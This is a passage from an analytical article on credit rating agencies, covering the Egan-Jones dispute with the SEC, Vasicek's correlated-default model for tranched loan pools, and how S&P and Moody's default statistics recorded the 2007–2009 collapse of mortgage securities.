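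In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned that commercial incentives could lead smaller agencies to rate private loans too generously. The following month Colm Kelleher, chair of the Swiss bank UBS, said that insurers were shopping around among small agencies for favourable ratings. He called this a systemic risk and compared it with what had happened before the subprime crisis. UBS competes with private lenders, so his motives warrant some caution, but that does not refute his claim.

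Some evidence now supports the critics. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) describes a study that found that ratings behind a growing part of the $1.8 trillion private credit market systematically understate risk. If the study is right, these ratings are poorly calibrated, and insurers that rely on them would hold too little capital.

Regulators have moved slowly on the ratings themselves. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) *Credit rating agencies multi-firm review* (2026), published in May and based on a sample of agencies, restates that agencies must check their methods against historical experience, monitor their ratings continuously and review them at least once a year, with controls as strong as those for new ratings. It doesn't mention private credit, and the FCA says it aimed to reinforce existing expectations, not add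 new ones. Checking methods against past defaults is sensible, but an agency with a short record and few defaults has very little to check them against. In the United States, Volkova's *SEC urges rigor as private credit market expands* (2026) describes a September 2026 SEC notice about valuations rather than ratings, which reminds companies to value private credit assets rigorously and disclose how they do it.

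### Egan-Jones's defence

Egan-Jones and the SEC have long disputed what the agency may rate. Courthouse News reported SEC allegations that the agency's 2008 application falsely claimed 150 outstanding ratings of asset-backed issuers and 50 of governments. The firm settled and accepted an 18-month ban on rating both classes, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Temporarily Bars Major NRSRO from Rating ABS issuers* (2013).

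Egan-Jones applied to return to both classes in October 2025. In March 2026 the SEC ordered a formal review, saying that the application and other information raised questions about whether the firm had the resources to "consistently produce credit ratings with integrity" (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt*, 2026). The SEC rejected the application on 12 August, saying that it contained inaccurate information about the firm's asset-backed business (Corso, *SEC Rejects Egan-Jones' Bid To Rate Gov't Securities, ABS*, 2026). The next day, Egan-Jones (2026) said that it expected to address any concerns and that its three existing registrations were unaffected. In October it hired a former branch chief from the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings as its senior director of ratings (Jarvis, *Egan-Jones Taps Ex-SEC Examiner To Oversee Ratings*, 2026).

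The firm's main defence is that investors pay for most of its ratings, while companies and other issuers pay the big agencies to rate their own debt. Egan-Jones (2026) says that this assures its independence. Having investors pay does remove the borrower's influence, and an investor deciding whether to buy a bond wants an honest opinion. But an insurer that already owns a loan, or has decided to buy it, benefits from a higher rating just as the borrower does, because the insurer can then hold less capital.

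An NRSRO may not issue a rating at the request of a client that supplied 10% or more of its revenue in the previous financial year. In November 2025 a client asked Egan-Jones for an unexpectedly large number of ratings, which would have taken that client's share of revenue over the limit, and in March 2026 the SEC refused a temporary exemption. Egan-Jones (2026) objected that the rule burdens small agencies most because they have fewer clients, and that the SEC had granted similar exemptions before. It put its own market share at 0.67%, by dollar value of debt rated. The objection is fair as far as competition goes, but a small agency also has more to lose by disappointing a large client.

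Egan-Jones also appeals to its record, saying that it warned about Enron, WorldCom and Lehman Brothers before the big agencies did, and that those agencies missed Tricolor and First Brands. The big agencies were late on Enron and Lehman. But a list of successful warnings doesn't show how many companies Egan-Jones warned about that went on to pay their debts, and an agency that gives low grades freely will be early on most failures. Default rates by grade are the right evidence for the claim, but the published tables have too little data to provide it for the AAA companies and withdrawn ratings described above.

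### Has publication changed anything?

It is hard to tell whether publishing the record made agencies more careful. The SEC's rules applied to every NRSRO at once, so there is no exempt group to compare them with, and other reforms arrived at the same time.

The most direct evidence comes from the economists Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang, who compared corporate bond ratings before and after the Dodd-Frank Act. They found no sign that the law had made ratings more accurate. Agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and bond and share prices reacted less to their downgrades. The economists attribute these changes to agencies becoming more cautious to protect themselves from blame. Their study evaluates the law as a whole, which also increased agencies' legal liability, and its data end before the standard tables began in 2015.

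Publication has at least helped outsiders find a bias. US law makes agencies report when certain analysts leave to work for a company that the agency had rated, and the SEC publishes the reports. The SEC cites a study by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia that used such reports from Fitch, Moody's and S&P. Over the last five quarters before an analyst's move, the agency's ratings of the future employer rose by an average of 0.23 of a grade step compared with other agencies' ratings. Outsiders could not have measured this small effect without the published reports and rating histories.

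There is even less evidence that investors choose agencies by their records. S&P, Moody's and Fitch still accounted for 94% of outstanding ratings at the end of 2023, after more than 15 years of compulsory statistics. Their market share may be a poor measure of what investors prefer, because the borrower usually chooses the agency. Private credit is a better test, since investors there have more say, and the growth of small agencies with short records suggests that those investors are not looking for a long default history. Insurance regulators' rules are one likely reason. If the grade alone determines how much capital an insurer must hold, a rating from an agency with a short record is as useful to the insurer as one from an agency with 40 years of data.

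The law gives the default record one direct use. When the SEC is deciding whether to suspend an agency from a class of ratings for lack of adequate resources, it must consider whether the agency has failed over a sustained period to rate that class accurately. In the Egan-Jones case, the reported reason for refusal was the accuracy of the application, and the firm's Exhibit 1 had no tables for the two classes it wanted to rate.

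## How a rating on a pool of loans becomes a forecast of joint losses

Asset-backed securities, one of the two classes that Egan-Jones wanted to rate, pay investors out of a pool of loans. An analyst rating one has to judge both the risk of each loan and the correlation between defaults, and for the safest securities the correlation matters most.

### Who loses first

Suppose a bank sells 100 loans of $1 million each to a company that exists only to hold them, and that a loan in default pays nothing. The company pays for the loans by selling three tranches, which are claims on the pool that take losses in a fixed order. The junior tranche takes the first $10 million of losses, the middle tranche the next $10 million, and the senior tranche the remaining $80 million. A tranche's attachment point is the share of the pool that must be lost before the tranche starts to lose money, so it is 10%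 for the middle tranche and 20% for the senior one.

| Loans that default | Junior tranche loses | Middle tranche loses | Senior tranche loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 6.25% |

Slicing the claims does not change the total loss. If each loan has a 5% chance of default over five years, the investors as a group should expect to lose $5 million. But the senior investors lose nothing until the 21st default.

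*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) gives the example of two bonds, each with a 10% chance of default, and a senior tranche that defaults only if both bonds do. If the bonds default independently, the senior tranche has a 1% chance of default. If they always default together, it has a 10% chance and is no safer than either bond. The senior tranche's rating therefore depends on how likely the bonds are to default together, which studying either bond alone would not reveal.

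The effect is much larger with more loans. If the 100 speculative-grade loans failed independently, the chance of more than 20 defaults would be about one in 50 million. Arrangers could therefore turn mediocre loans into large amounts of top-rated debt. Coval and colleagues cite a Fitch estimate that about 60% of structured securities worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate issues.

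### One shared factor

Loans do not default independently, so an analyst needs a model of how their defaults are linked. The mathematician Oldrich Vasicek worked out the standard model in confidential notes. He gave the formula for a very large pool in *Limiting Loan Loss Probability Distribution* (1991) and published the full derivation in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value* (2002).

In the model, a borrower defaults if its assets are worth less than it owes when the loan falls due. Vasicek converts the change in each borrower's assets into a score, *X*, that follows the normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. N(*z*) is the probability that *X* is below *z*, and its inverse, N⁻¹, turns a probability back into a score. For example, N(−1.645) is 5%, so N⁻¹(5%) is −1.645, and a loan with a 5% chance of default fails when its borrower's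 score is below −1.645.

Each score has two parts:

*X* = √*r* · *Y* + √(1−*r*) · *Z*

*Y* is the same for every borrower and can stand for the state of the economy. *Z* is the borrower's own luck, independent of everyone else's. The correlation between any two borrowers' asset values is *r*. If *r* is zero, only each borrower's own luck matters, and if it is one, all borrowers succeed or fail together.

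Now hold the economy fixed at some value of *Y*. The only differences left are matters of individual luck, which average out in a large pool, so the share of loans that default settles at

N((N⁻¹(*p*) − √*r* · *Y*) / √(1−*r*))

where *p* is each loan's probability of default. The share exceeds some level *x* whenever *Y* is bad enough. Solving for that value of *Y* gives the formula for the whole pool:

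P(more than *x* of the loans default) = N((N⁻¹(*p*) − √(1−*r*) · N⁻¹(*x*)) / √*r*)

In a large pool, the borrowers' individual risks average out, so a forecast that the senior tranche will be safe is a forecast that the shared factor will not get worse than a certain point.

Li (1999), in *On Default Correlation*, put the problem in more general terms using copulas, which are functions that join each borrower's default probability into a joint distribution for all of them. Li points out that there is "no unique solution", because any set of individual default probabilities is compatible with many joint distributions. He also shows that CreditMetrics, a widely used system for measuring credit risk, was already using the normal copula, which links borrowers in the same way as Vasicek's model. By 2004 all three big agencies had software of this kind for rating pools.

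### The same loans at two correlations

Suppose each loan in a large pool has a 5% chance of default over five years. The table shows what share of the pool defaults in different states of the economy, at correlations of 0.05 and 0.20.

| Shared factor *Y* | Chance of a value this bad or worse | Defaults if *r* = 0.05 | Defaults if *r* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 84% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| 0 | 50% | 4.6% | 3.3% |
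| −1 | 16% | 7.2% | 9.0% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11.0% | 20.1% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 15.9% | 36.7% |

The default rate in both columns averages 5% over all states of the economy. The higher correlation lowers the rate in good times and raises it sharply in bad times.

For the senior tranche, *x* is 20% and N⁻¹(20%) is −0.842. At *r* = 0.20, the formula gives N(−2.0), or about 2.3%. At *r* = 0.05, it gives N(−3.7), or about 0.01%. The senior tranche is about 200 times as likely to lose money at the higher *r*, although the loans are equally risky in both cases.

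The middle tranche, which attaches at 10%, has about a 3.8% chance of loss at the lower correlation and 13% at the higher one. Coval and colleagues reproduce the five-year default rates that Fitch used in its model, about 0.1% for AAA bonds and 3.7% for BBB- bonds. By those rates, the higher correlation lowers the senior tranche from AAA to BBB-, and the middle tranche from roughly BBB-, the lowest investment grade, to B.

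These figures are for a very large pool. With only 100 loans, the luck of individual loans doesn't fully average out, and Vasicek's exact formula gives about 0.07% and 2.5% for the senior tranche, a gap of a factor of about 36. Lucas, Klaassen and Spreij (1999), in *An analytic approach to credit risk of large corporate bond and loan portfolios*, found that the large-pool approximation needs at least 300 loans if they are fairly similar and about 800 if they are not. Vasicek also compared his formula with a simulation of a real bank's 479 loans, using 14 shared factors, and the fit was reasonably good even for severe losses. But that test compared one normal model with a more detailed one, not with actual losses.

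### Tranches made of tranches

Middle tranches were hard to sell. According to the FCIC, the US commission that investigated the financial crisis, collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) became a new source of demand for them. These CDOs buy middle tranches from many mortgage pools, combine them in a new pool and sell tranches of that pool. Most of the new tranches could be rated AAA, even though everything in the pool had a middling grade.

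Coval and colleagues give an example with four bonds, each with a 10% chance of default, split into two pools of two. Each pool's junior tranche fails if either of its bonds defaults, which has a 19% chance when the two defaults are independent. Pooling the two junior tranches and slicing again produces a new senior tranche that fails only if both junior tranches do. If the two pools are unrelated, the new tranche has a 3.6% chance of failing. If the junior tranches always fail together, the chance is 19%, nearly twice the default risk of each original bond.

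Underestimating the correlation between loans causes two errors in rating a CDO built from the middle tranches of other loan pools. It makes each middle tranche look safer than it is, so the estimated default rate of the CDO's assets is too low. It also makes those assets look less correlated with each other than they are. The tranches are more closely correlated than the original loans were, because pooling removes most of the borrowers' individual luck and leaves mainly the shared factor. The tranches are also thin, so a downturn severe enough to damage one can wipe out many. A tranche covering losses between 10% and 20% of its pool is untouched when losses reach 10% and worthless when they reach 20%.

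Suppose a rater applies the formula to the loans with *r* = 0.05, which gives each middle tranche a 3.8% chance of default, and then applies it to the middle tranches with the same *r*. If any tranche that starts to lose counts as a total loss, the chance that more than a fifth of them fail is about one in 90,000. But if *r* is really 0.20 and the same economy drives every pool, all the middle tranches lose a fifth of their value once 12% of the loans default, which has about a 9% chance of happening.

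### Small errors in the inputs

Like the correlation, the loans' probability of default can be wrong. *A Generalized Single Factor Model of Portfolio Credit Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, notes that the standard model treats this probability as fixed and known. Coval and colleagues tested what happens when either input is wrong.

They simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of default over five years and returned half its value if it defaulted. The junior tranche of each pool took the first 6% of losses, the middle tranche the next 6% and the senior tranche the remaining 88%, so the senior tranche lost money only if more than 24 bonds defaulted. They then combined the 40 middle tranches into a second CDO, often called a CDO-squared, and divided it into tranches the same way. This table gives the ratings, without pluses and minuses,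 after changes to the inputs.

| Change to the inputs | First CDO, middle | First CDO, senior | CDO-squared, middle | CDO-squared, senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | BBB | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Correlation setting 20% → 40% | BB | A | B | AAA |
| Correlation setting 20% → 60% | B | BBB | C | AAA |
| Default probability 5% → 7.5% | B | AAA | BBB | AAA |
| Default probability 5% → 10% | CCC | A | Below the scale | AAA |
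| Default probability 5% → 12.5% | CC | BBB | Below the scale | B |

An increase in default probability from 5% to 7.5% would leave the underlying bonds within the BB range but lower the middle tranche of the CDO-squared from AAA to BBB. At 10%, that tranche loses half its expected payoff.

The first CDO's senior tranche holds up much better than its rating suggests. Doubling the default probability reduces its expected payoff by 0.01%, compared with 8% for the middle tranche and 55% for the junior one. Its rating still falls to A, because the top grades have such low default rates that a tiny increase in risk moves a tranche down several of them. Coval and colleagues consider large losses on senior tranches like this one implausible without an economic catastrophe. The simulation suggests that ratings on ordinary senior tranches were more precise than the inputs could justify, and that CDO-squared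 tranches could lose much of their value after a modest error in those inputs.

The 20% correlation setting appears to be √*r* in Vasicek's formula, the weight on the shared factor, rather than *r* itself. If *r* were 0.20, the first CDO's middle tranche would have about a 9% chance of default, but the simulation gives 2.07%. A pool of 100 bonds produces that figure at *r* = 0.04, which is 0.20 squared. If that is right, the baseline assumes very little correlation, and the 40% row corresponds to an *r* of 0.16.

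The simulation also assumes that defaults in different pools are unrelated. This favours the CDO-squared, whose senior tranche might have lost its AAA sooner if a single downturn had hit all 40 pools. Coval and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers do not describe any particular market, but defaults in real mortgage pools were more closely linked than the simulation assumes, since many pools held loans made in the same years and places. Coval and colleagues recommend that agencies treat the inputs as uncertain when they set ratings, and accept that far fewer securities would then qualify for AAA.

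### Loan-by-loan scores cannot see correlation

Someone who kept score of the forecasts for individual loans would never detect this kind of error. Suppose a forecaster gives loan *i* a default probability of *q*ᵢ, and let *D*ᵢ be 1 if the loan defaults and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score, the logarithmic score and every other loan-by-loan score add up some function *s*(*q*ᵢ, *D*ᵢ) over all the loans. If the true probability for each loan is *p*ᵢ, the expected total is

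Σ [*p*ᵢ · *s*(*q*ᵢ, 1) + (1 − *p*ᵢ) · *s*(*q*ᵢ, 0)]

This follows because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the terms are related. Only the individual probabilities appear in the result, so the correlation between the loans cannot affect it.

Two forecasters who both give every loan in a pool of 100 a 5% chance of default, but disagree about correlation, always get the same Brier score because their forecasts for each loan are identical. If three loans default, both score 0.0295. If 30 default, both score 0.2725, even though one had warned that so many defaults were possible and the other had all but ruled them out.

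Correlation between defaults affects how much the scores vary from one period to the next, but that variation comes from the loans and doesn't favor either forecaster. To tell the two forecasters apart, the scorer has to ask each for the probability of a joint event, such as more than a fifth of the pool defaulting, and score that answer too.

That is the right question, but scoring the answer takes a long time. If all the pools depend on the same economy, each five-year period is a single trial, as it might be for AAA companies. Ruling out a 2.3% chance of an event would then take about 130 periods in which it didn't happen, or some 650 years.

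### What the data could show before 2007

An agency could object that ordinary variation in default rates is enough to estimate the correlation. This is true in Vasicek's model. If the average default rate is 5%, the share of a large pool that defaults has a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points at *r* = 0.05 and 5.2 points at *r* = 0.20, so an analyst with enough periods of data could estimate *r* without ever seeing a fifth of the pool default.

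This is a good answer for companies, because their long default record shows that defaults cluster. Of the companies that Moody's rated Ba (its equivalent of BB) at the start of 1974, 6.1% defaulted within ten years. For the ten years from 1981, the figure was 21.2%. Analysts could also estimate from share prices how closely companies' fortunes were linked.

Neither source helped much with mortgage-backed securities, which have no share prices and had defaulted so rarely that S&P struggled to get a stable estimate from the defaults. The third possible source was the market price of tranches, from which traders can infer the correlation that buyers are assuming, but no index of subprime mortgage tranches existed until February 2007. Instead, Moody's looked at how often its own ratings had changed together, Fitch used expert judgment, and S&P chose a correlation of 0.3 between securities of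 the same type, the figure it already used for companies in the same industry.

Plentiful mortgage records could show which borrowers were riskier and how loans in one region fared in a local slump. But the pools were supposed to be safe because they spread loans across regions, and the records did not show how the loans would behave if house prices fell nationally. Subprime lending, to borrowers with weak credit, was also new on this scale. Coval and colleagues report that it grew from $96.8 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, a period when house prices mostly rose.

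They also quote an investor's account of a call with Fitch in March 2007. Fitch's staff reportedly said their model assumed that house prices would keep rising by low or mid single-digit percentages, as they had for 50 years. The staff reportedly added that if prices fell by 1% or 2% for an extended period, the model would break down completely and the damage might reach AA or AAA tranches. This is one critic's recollection, but the model it describes had no data on the bad values of *Y* that determine whether a senior tranche fails. House prices then fell across the country. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) attributes the failures that followed partly to models that ignored economy-wide correlation, though it describes its evidence for this as anecdotal.

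A record of few defaults is also easy to misread. In the model, the default rate is below 3.3% in half of all periods at *r* = 0.20, but in only a quarter at *r* = 0.05. If the long-run average is known to be 5%, a period with so few defaults is evidence for the higher correlation. An analyst who doesn't know the average will probably conclude that the loans are safe.

Even a good estimate of correlation would not have been enough to determine the chance of severe losses. Babbs and Johnson (1999), in *Severe loss probabilities in portfolio credit risk models*, calculated the full range of outcomes compatible with a given default probability and a given correlation between pairs of loans, and found that the chance of severe losses could still vary widely.

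One of Li's other copulas shows why. It mixes a case in which either all the loans default or none do with a case in which they default independently. If the first case has a 5.8% chance and each loan has a 5% chance of default, any two loans are as likely to default together as in Vasicek's model with *r* = 0.20. But the chance that more than a fifth of the loans default is 2.3% in Vasicek's model and 0.29% in the mixture. The chance that more than half default is 0.01% in Vasicek's model and still 0.29% in the mixture.

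Which model is more cautious therefore depends on where the tranche attaches. Distinguishing the models requires data on severe losses, and very little existed for subprime mortgage pools before 2007.

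## Mortgage securities rated in 2005 to 2007, and what the default statistics said

The agencies had few severe losses to learn from, but S&P did have a long default record for structured finance, the industry's name for tranched securities of every kind. Its parent company, McGraw-Hill, published that record in its *Investor Fact Book 2009/2010* under the heading "Meeting the Test of Time". Between 1978 and 2008, 0.18% of structured securities rated AAA had defaulted within five years. The rate for AAA companies, from 1981 to 2008, was 0.27%. On these figures, an AAA tranche was a third less likely to default than an AAA company.

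The fact book's data ran to December 2008, when S&P had been lowering structured ratings faster than it raised them for about 18 months. By the end of 2019, the five-year default rate for AAA structured securities was 3.65%, according to S&P Global Ratings, about 20 times the figure in the fact book. S&P changed its counting rules between the two dates, which accounts for some of the gap, but most of the defaults in the record happened after the fact book's data ended.

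### Why the average was so low

The fact book's number was probably an accurate count, and it had three features that kept it low.

Most of the risky securities were too new to count fully in S&P's five-year default rate. S&P builds that rate from five one-year rates, and the fifth can use only securities rated at least five years earlier. With data to the end of 2008, that meant securities rated by the end of 2003. Securities first rated in 2006 could affect only the first two rates, and AAA securities almost never default that early. S&P Global Ratings' table for 1976 to 2022 implies that 0.06% of them default in the first year, 0.25% in the second, 0.71% in the third, 1.22% in the fourth and 1.33% in the fifth.

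Losses also took a long time to count as defaults. When a homeowner stops paying, the loss isn't known until the lender forecloses and sells the house, and the lower tranches absorb that loss first. S&P records a default only when it lowers a security's rating to D, so a cut from AAA to CC adds nothing to the default rate.

The following table, from S&P's study for 2019, shows the delay. It gives the percentage of securities at each grade on 1 January that defaulted by the end of the year.

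| Year | All grades | AAA | BBB | CCC | CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 17.13 | 18.28 |
| 2007 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 22.22 | 24.18 |
| 2008 | 2.64 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 57.15 | 27.11 |
| 2009 | 10.74 | 0.22 | 5.71 | 49.04 | 64.57 |
| 2010 | 8.34 | 0.14 | 1.84 | 16.08 | 38.30 |
| 2011 | 10.28 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 13.46 | 51.93 |
| 2012 | 11.46 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 19.59 | 44.79 |
| 2013 | 6.92 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 8.90 | 37.59 |

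The overall rate peaked in 2012, four years after the fact book's data ended and five years after the downgrades began.

The third feature was the long run of good years from 1976 to 2007, when the annual default rate for all structured securities never reached 0.4%. The fact book's average covered three decades, and US house prices did not fall far nationwide until the last two years of the period.

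The same table also shows that a one-year default rate can reveal little about a slow collapse. The AAA column never exceeds 0.33%, even in 2008. The BBB column peaks at 5.71%, and compounding its five rates for 2008 to 2012 gives a total of about 10%. Yet S&P's five-year default rate for BBB securities peaked at 48.8% in 2012, so nearly half of those rated BBB in 2007 had defaulted five years later. The gap arose because S&P downgraded most of the failing securities before they defaulted. A security rated BBB in 2007 might have been rated CC by 1 January 2010, and if it defaulted that year, the default counted against CC. Scoring the ratings one year at a time would therefore have shown bad results concentrated in grades that already indicated a high risk of default.

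### Two agencies, two counts of the collapse

Moody's used a different counting rule. In *Default and Loss Rates of Structured Finance Securities: 1993–2009*, it reported 12,726 newly impaired tranches in 2008 and 14,049 in 2009. Moody's treats a security as impaired if it has missed a payment or lost principal and has not made up the shortfall, or if Moody's has cut its rating to Ca or C, the two lowest grades. The second test lets Moody's count a security as impaired before it misses a payment or loses principal.

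Moody's count of impairments rose by 10% between 2008 and 2009, while S&P's default rate quadrupled. The comparison is rough because the agencies rated different sets of securities, but the pattern is what one would expect from their definitions. Moody's had recorded about half of its two-year total by the end of 2008, when S&P's default rate had barely begun to climb. Readers could have seen from Moody's 2008 impairment figures, but not from S&P's long-run AAA average, that something had gone badly wrong.

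Downgrades gave an even earlier signal. In *Credit Rating Crisis*, the economists Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz counted 36,346 tranches that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008. Nearly a third of them had been rated AAA.

### Which grades, years and products failed

The next table compares the average default rates of structured securities (1976 to 2022) with those of companies (1981 to 2024), in percent. The last column covers only structured securities and shows how their default rates grew over time.

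| Rating on 1 January | Structured, one year | Companies, one year | Structured, five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.06 | 0.00 | 3.53 |
| AA | 0.22 | 0.02 | 7.84 |
| A | 0.40 | 0.05 | 10.86 |
| BBB | 0.97 | 0.14 | 17.68 |
| BB | 1.96 | 0.56 | 22.38 |
| B | 4.31 | 2.93 | 32.02 |
| CCC | 14.63 | 26.12 | 45.78 |

At every horizon from one year to ten, a higher rating went with a lower default rate, and S&P says its ratings appear to have ranked creditworthiness successfully. But structured default rates exceeded corporate ones by the largest multiples near the top of the scale. Within a year, AA securities defaulted 11 times as often as AA companies, while B securities defaulted only one and a half times as often as B companies. (The company figure in the last row covers everything rated CCC or lower, which partly explains why it is higher than the structured one.) Errors about correlation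 should produce this pattern, because correlation affects the safest tranches most.

S&P also claims that a letter means roughly the same thing in every market, but the record contradicts this. In 2019 the five-year default rate for structured securities rated AAA, the top grade, was 3.65%, above the 3.44% that Sheridan reports for companies rated BBB-, the lowest investment grade. The gap has since widened.

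Default rates were highest for securities first rated during the boom. Among securities first rated in 2003, an average of 1.4% a year have defaulted. The rate was 2.4% for 2004, 5.7% for 2005, 9.7% for 2006 and 10.5% for 2007. It fell to 4.3% for 2008 and 0.3% for 2010. S&P downgraded more than a third of the surviving 2006 and 2007 securities in an average year.

The type of asset and the country mattered as much. These are the average one-year default rates through 2022, in percent.

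| Securities backed by | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Home mortgages (RMBS) | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Corporate loans and other debt securities (CLOs and CDOs) | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Commercial property loans | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Car loans, credit cards, student loans and similar | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Few securities backed by car loans, credit cards and similar debt defaulted during the crisis, and only 0.02% of those rated AAA have defaulted within five years. Their worldwide default rate in 2009 was 0.37%, against 10.74% for all structured securities. The same agencies rated them on the same scale as mortgage securities, and they had the same kind of tranches.

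### Forecast and outcome for AAA CDOs

CDOs built from mortgage securities did worst of all. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that S&P had put the five-year chance of default for AAA CDO tranches at 0.12%, or about one in 850. Around 28% defaulted, more than 200 times the forecast. Fideres, a consultancy, says that for CDOs of asset-backed securities issued in 2006, an AAA rating implied an even lower chance of default, less than 0.01% over the security's whole life.

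An incorrect forecast is a much more plausible explanation for these defaults than bad luck. One bad period doesn't prove that the 0.12% forecast was wrong, since it allows for years in which many tranches fail together, but Vasicek's formula gives a rough estimate of how unlikely this one was. If each tranche had a 0.12% chance of default and the correlation between them was 0.3, the figure S&P used for securities of the same type, the chance that 28% or more would default is about one in 600,000. Doubling the correlation to 0.6 raises the chance to about one in 3,500.

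This is a rare case in which a single period settles the question. One trial cannot distinguish a forecast of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, but it can provide strong evidence against a forecast if an event occurs that was forecast to be nearly impossible. Unfortunately, that evidence is available only once the loss has occurred.

### Separating the causes

The post-mortems blame house-price assumptions, bad loan data and the CDO structure, and the default record helps to show what each contributed.

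The FCIC found that the model Moody's introduced for subprime pools in late 2006 ran each pool through 1,250 economic scenarios. House prices rose about 4% a year on average across the scenarios, and the model gave little weight to a sharp nationwide fall. Moody's did not change that weighting as prices climbed to record levels. In effect, it made a mistaken forecast of nationwide house prices, a shared risk that spreading loans across regions cannot reduce. Securities backed by car loans and credit cards survived, which supports this explanation, since a general failure of tranching would have hurt them too.

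Falling house prices cannot fully explain the defaults, however. Prices also fell steeply in Spain and Ireland, yet S&P Global reports that only 1.5% of European RMBS tranches have ever defaulted. European borrowers usually remain personally liable for what they owe after losing the house, and the quality of the loans also differed.

The FCIC's best evidence on loan quality comes from Clayton Holdings, a firm that banks hired to check samples of the mortgages they were buying. From January 2006 to June 2007, 28% of the loans it examined failed to meet the required standards, and the banks accepted 39% of those anyway, or about one in nine of all the loans sampled. The banks did not have the remaining loans checked, so a similar share of those probably had defects that nobody found. Moody's did not sample loans either and relied on the data that issuers supplied. Even a perfect model of house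 prices would have produced ratings that were too high, because the default probabilities it started from described better loans than the ones in the pools.

Default rates rose from the 2003 securities to the 2007 ones, but default rates by year of issue cannot show how much of the rise came from falling loan quality and how much from the timing of the loans. All the securities went through the same slump, but homeowners who borrowed in 2003 had seen three years of rising prices before it began, and could often sell or refinance for more than they owed. Borrowers from 2006 had no such gains, so later securities would have had more defaults even if loan quality had stayed the same.

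The third cause, CDOs built from RMBS tranches, made the other two worse. The FCIC found that Moody's estimated the default risk of the mortgage securities in a CDO almost entirely from its own ratings of them, without examining the underlying loans. Any error in those ratings therefore carried over into the CDO's rating, where thin tranches and common exposure to house prices made it larger.

In *Collateral Damage* (2011), Larry Cordell, Yilin Huang and Meredith Williams identified 727 CDOs of this kind, issued between 1999 and 2007 and worth $641 billion. They estimated that investors would eventually write off $420 billion, or 65%. They also found that about $5.5 billion of BBB-rated subprime bonds had been used in CDOs about 12 times over, partly through derivatives that copied their performance, creating $64 billion of CDO assets. An analyst who treated those assets as separate securities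 would have counted the same few billion dollars of loans many times.

The European record supports their account. S&P Global finds that 5.3% of all European tranches defaulted at some point. Most of the defaults were in certain kinds of structured credit, notably CDOs backed mainly by US RMBS, where the underlying mortgages had been tranched twice. European CLOs, which hold company loans, had a lifetime default rate of 0.5%.

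Benmelech and Dlugosz add a possible cause outside the models, ratings shopping. Tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if issuers chose the agency with the most generous opinion. The agencies' incentives and emails later became evidence in court.

### The AAA securities that lost little

Most of these post-mortems describe AAA mortgage ratings as a disaster. The FCIC reports that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig checked how much investors in such securities actually lost, and reached a more favourable verdict in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018).

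Ospina and Uhlig assembled data on private-label RMBS (those without a guarantee from a government-backed agency) issued up to 2008 and followed the payments to the end of 2013. AAA securities made up most of the market, and their average cumulative loss was 2.3%. Subprime AAA securities, supposedly the centre of the crisis, did particularly well. A small share of the securities accounted for most of the losses. Ospina and Uhlig conclude that the agencies had misrated AAA securities only modestly.

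Their finding is compatible with the default rates above because the two use different measures. S&P counts a security as defaulted if it fails to pay even a small part of what it owes, the same as if it had lost everything. S&P's rates also give every tranche equal weight, although AAA tranches were much the largest. A downgrade records an agency's opinion, which may prove too pessimistic. Falling interest rates and government support after 2008 also helped borrowers keep paying, and the agencies deserve no credit for that in judging their 2006 ratings.

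The 2.3% loss is still worse than the ratings implied. A default can at most wipe out the whole investment, so the average loss on a group of securities cannot exceed the share that default. An investor who took the fact book's five-year default rate of 0.18% as a forecast would therefore have expected to lose at most 0.18% over that period. The actual loss was about 13 times that, although some of these securities had eight years or more to lose money. It was also large for bonds that typically paid only a little more than government bonds.

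Ospina and Uhlig do change the account of where the ratings failed. The first layer of tranches, built directly on home loans, mostly protected its senior investors through the worst fall in house prices since the Depression. This agrees with the simulation by Coval and colleagues, in which the ordinary senior tranche lost very little even when its rating dropped several grades. The catastrophic errors were in the tranches below AAA and in the CDOs made from them. So the agencies' forecasts of joint losses were too optimistic for the first layer and almost worthless for the CDOs.

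### How many times to count one deal

The record also depends on how S&P counts its AAA securities. A single mortgage deal often has several AAA tranches, which differ in when they are repaid but perform almost identically. In studies published before 2018, S&P generally counted only one of them per deal, to stop deals with many AAA tranches from dominating the averages. Since then it has counted them all. S&P made the change for completeness and consistency with its other reporting, such as regulatory filings.

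Suppose, for example, that 100 deals each have at least one AAA tranche, and that in ten of them every AAA tranche defaults.

| AAA tranches per deal | Rate counting one per deal | Rate counting all |
|---|---|---|
| Eight in failed deals, two in sound ones | 10% | 31% |
| Two in failed deals, eight in sound ones | 10% | 2.7% |

The same ten deals have failed in both rows, but the published AAA default rate could be 2.7%, 10% or 31%. An appendix to S&P's study for 2019 charts the effect of the change on some of its statistics. The fact book's 0.18% comes from before the change and the 3.65% from after it, so the twentyfold difference reflects both the new rule and new losses.

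An investor who wants to know how AAA securities as a whole have performed needs to count all of them. But someone using the record to test a forecast needs to know how many separate trials it contains, and eight tranches that default or survive together are closer to one trial than to eight. The old rule came nearer to counting separate trials, though it still treated thousands of deals that depended on the same house prices as independent.

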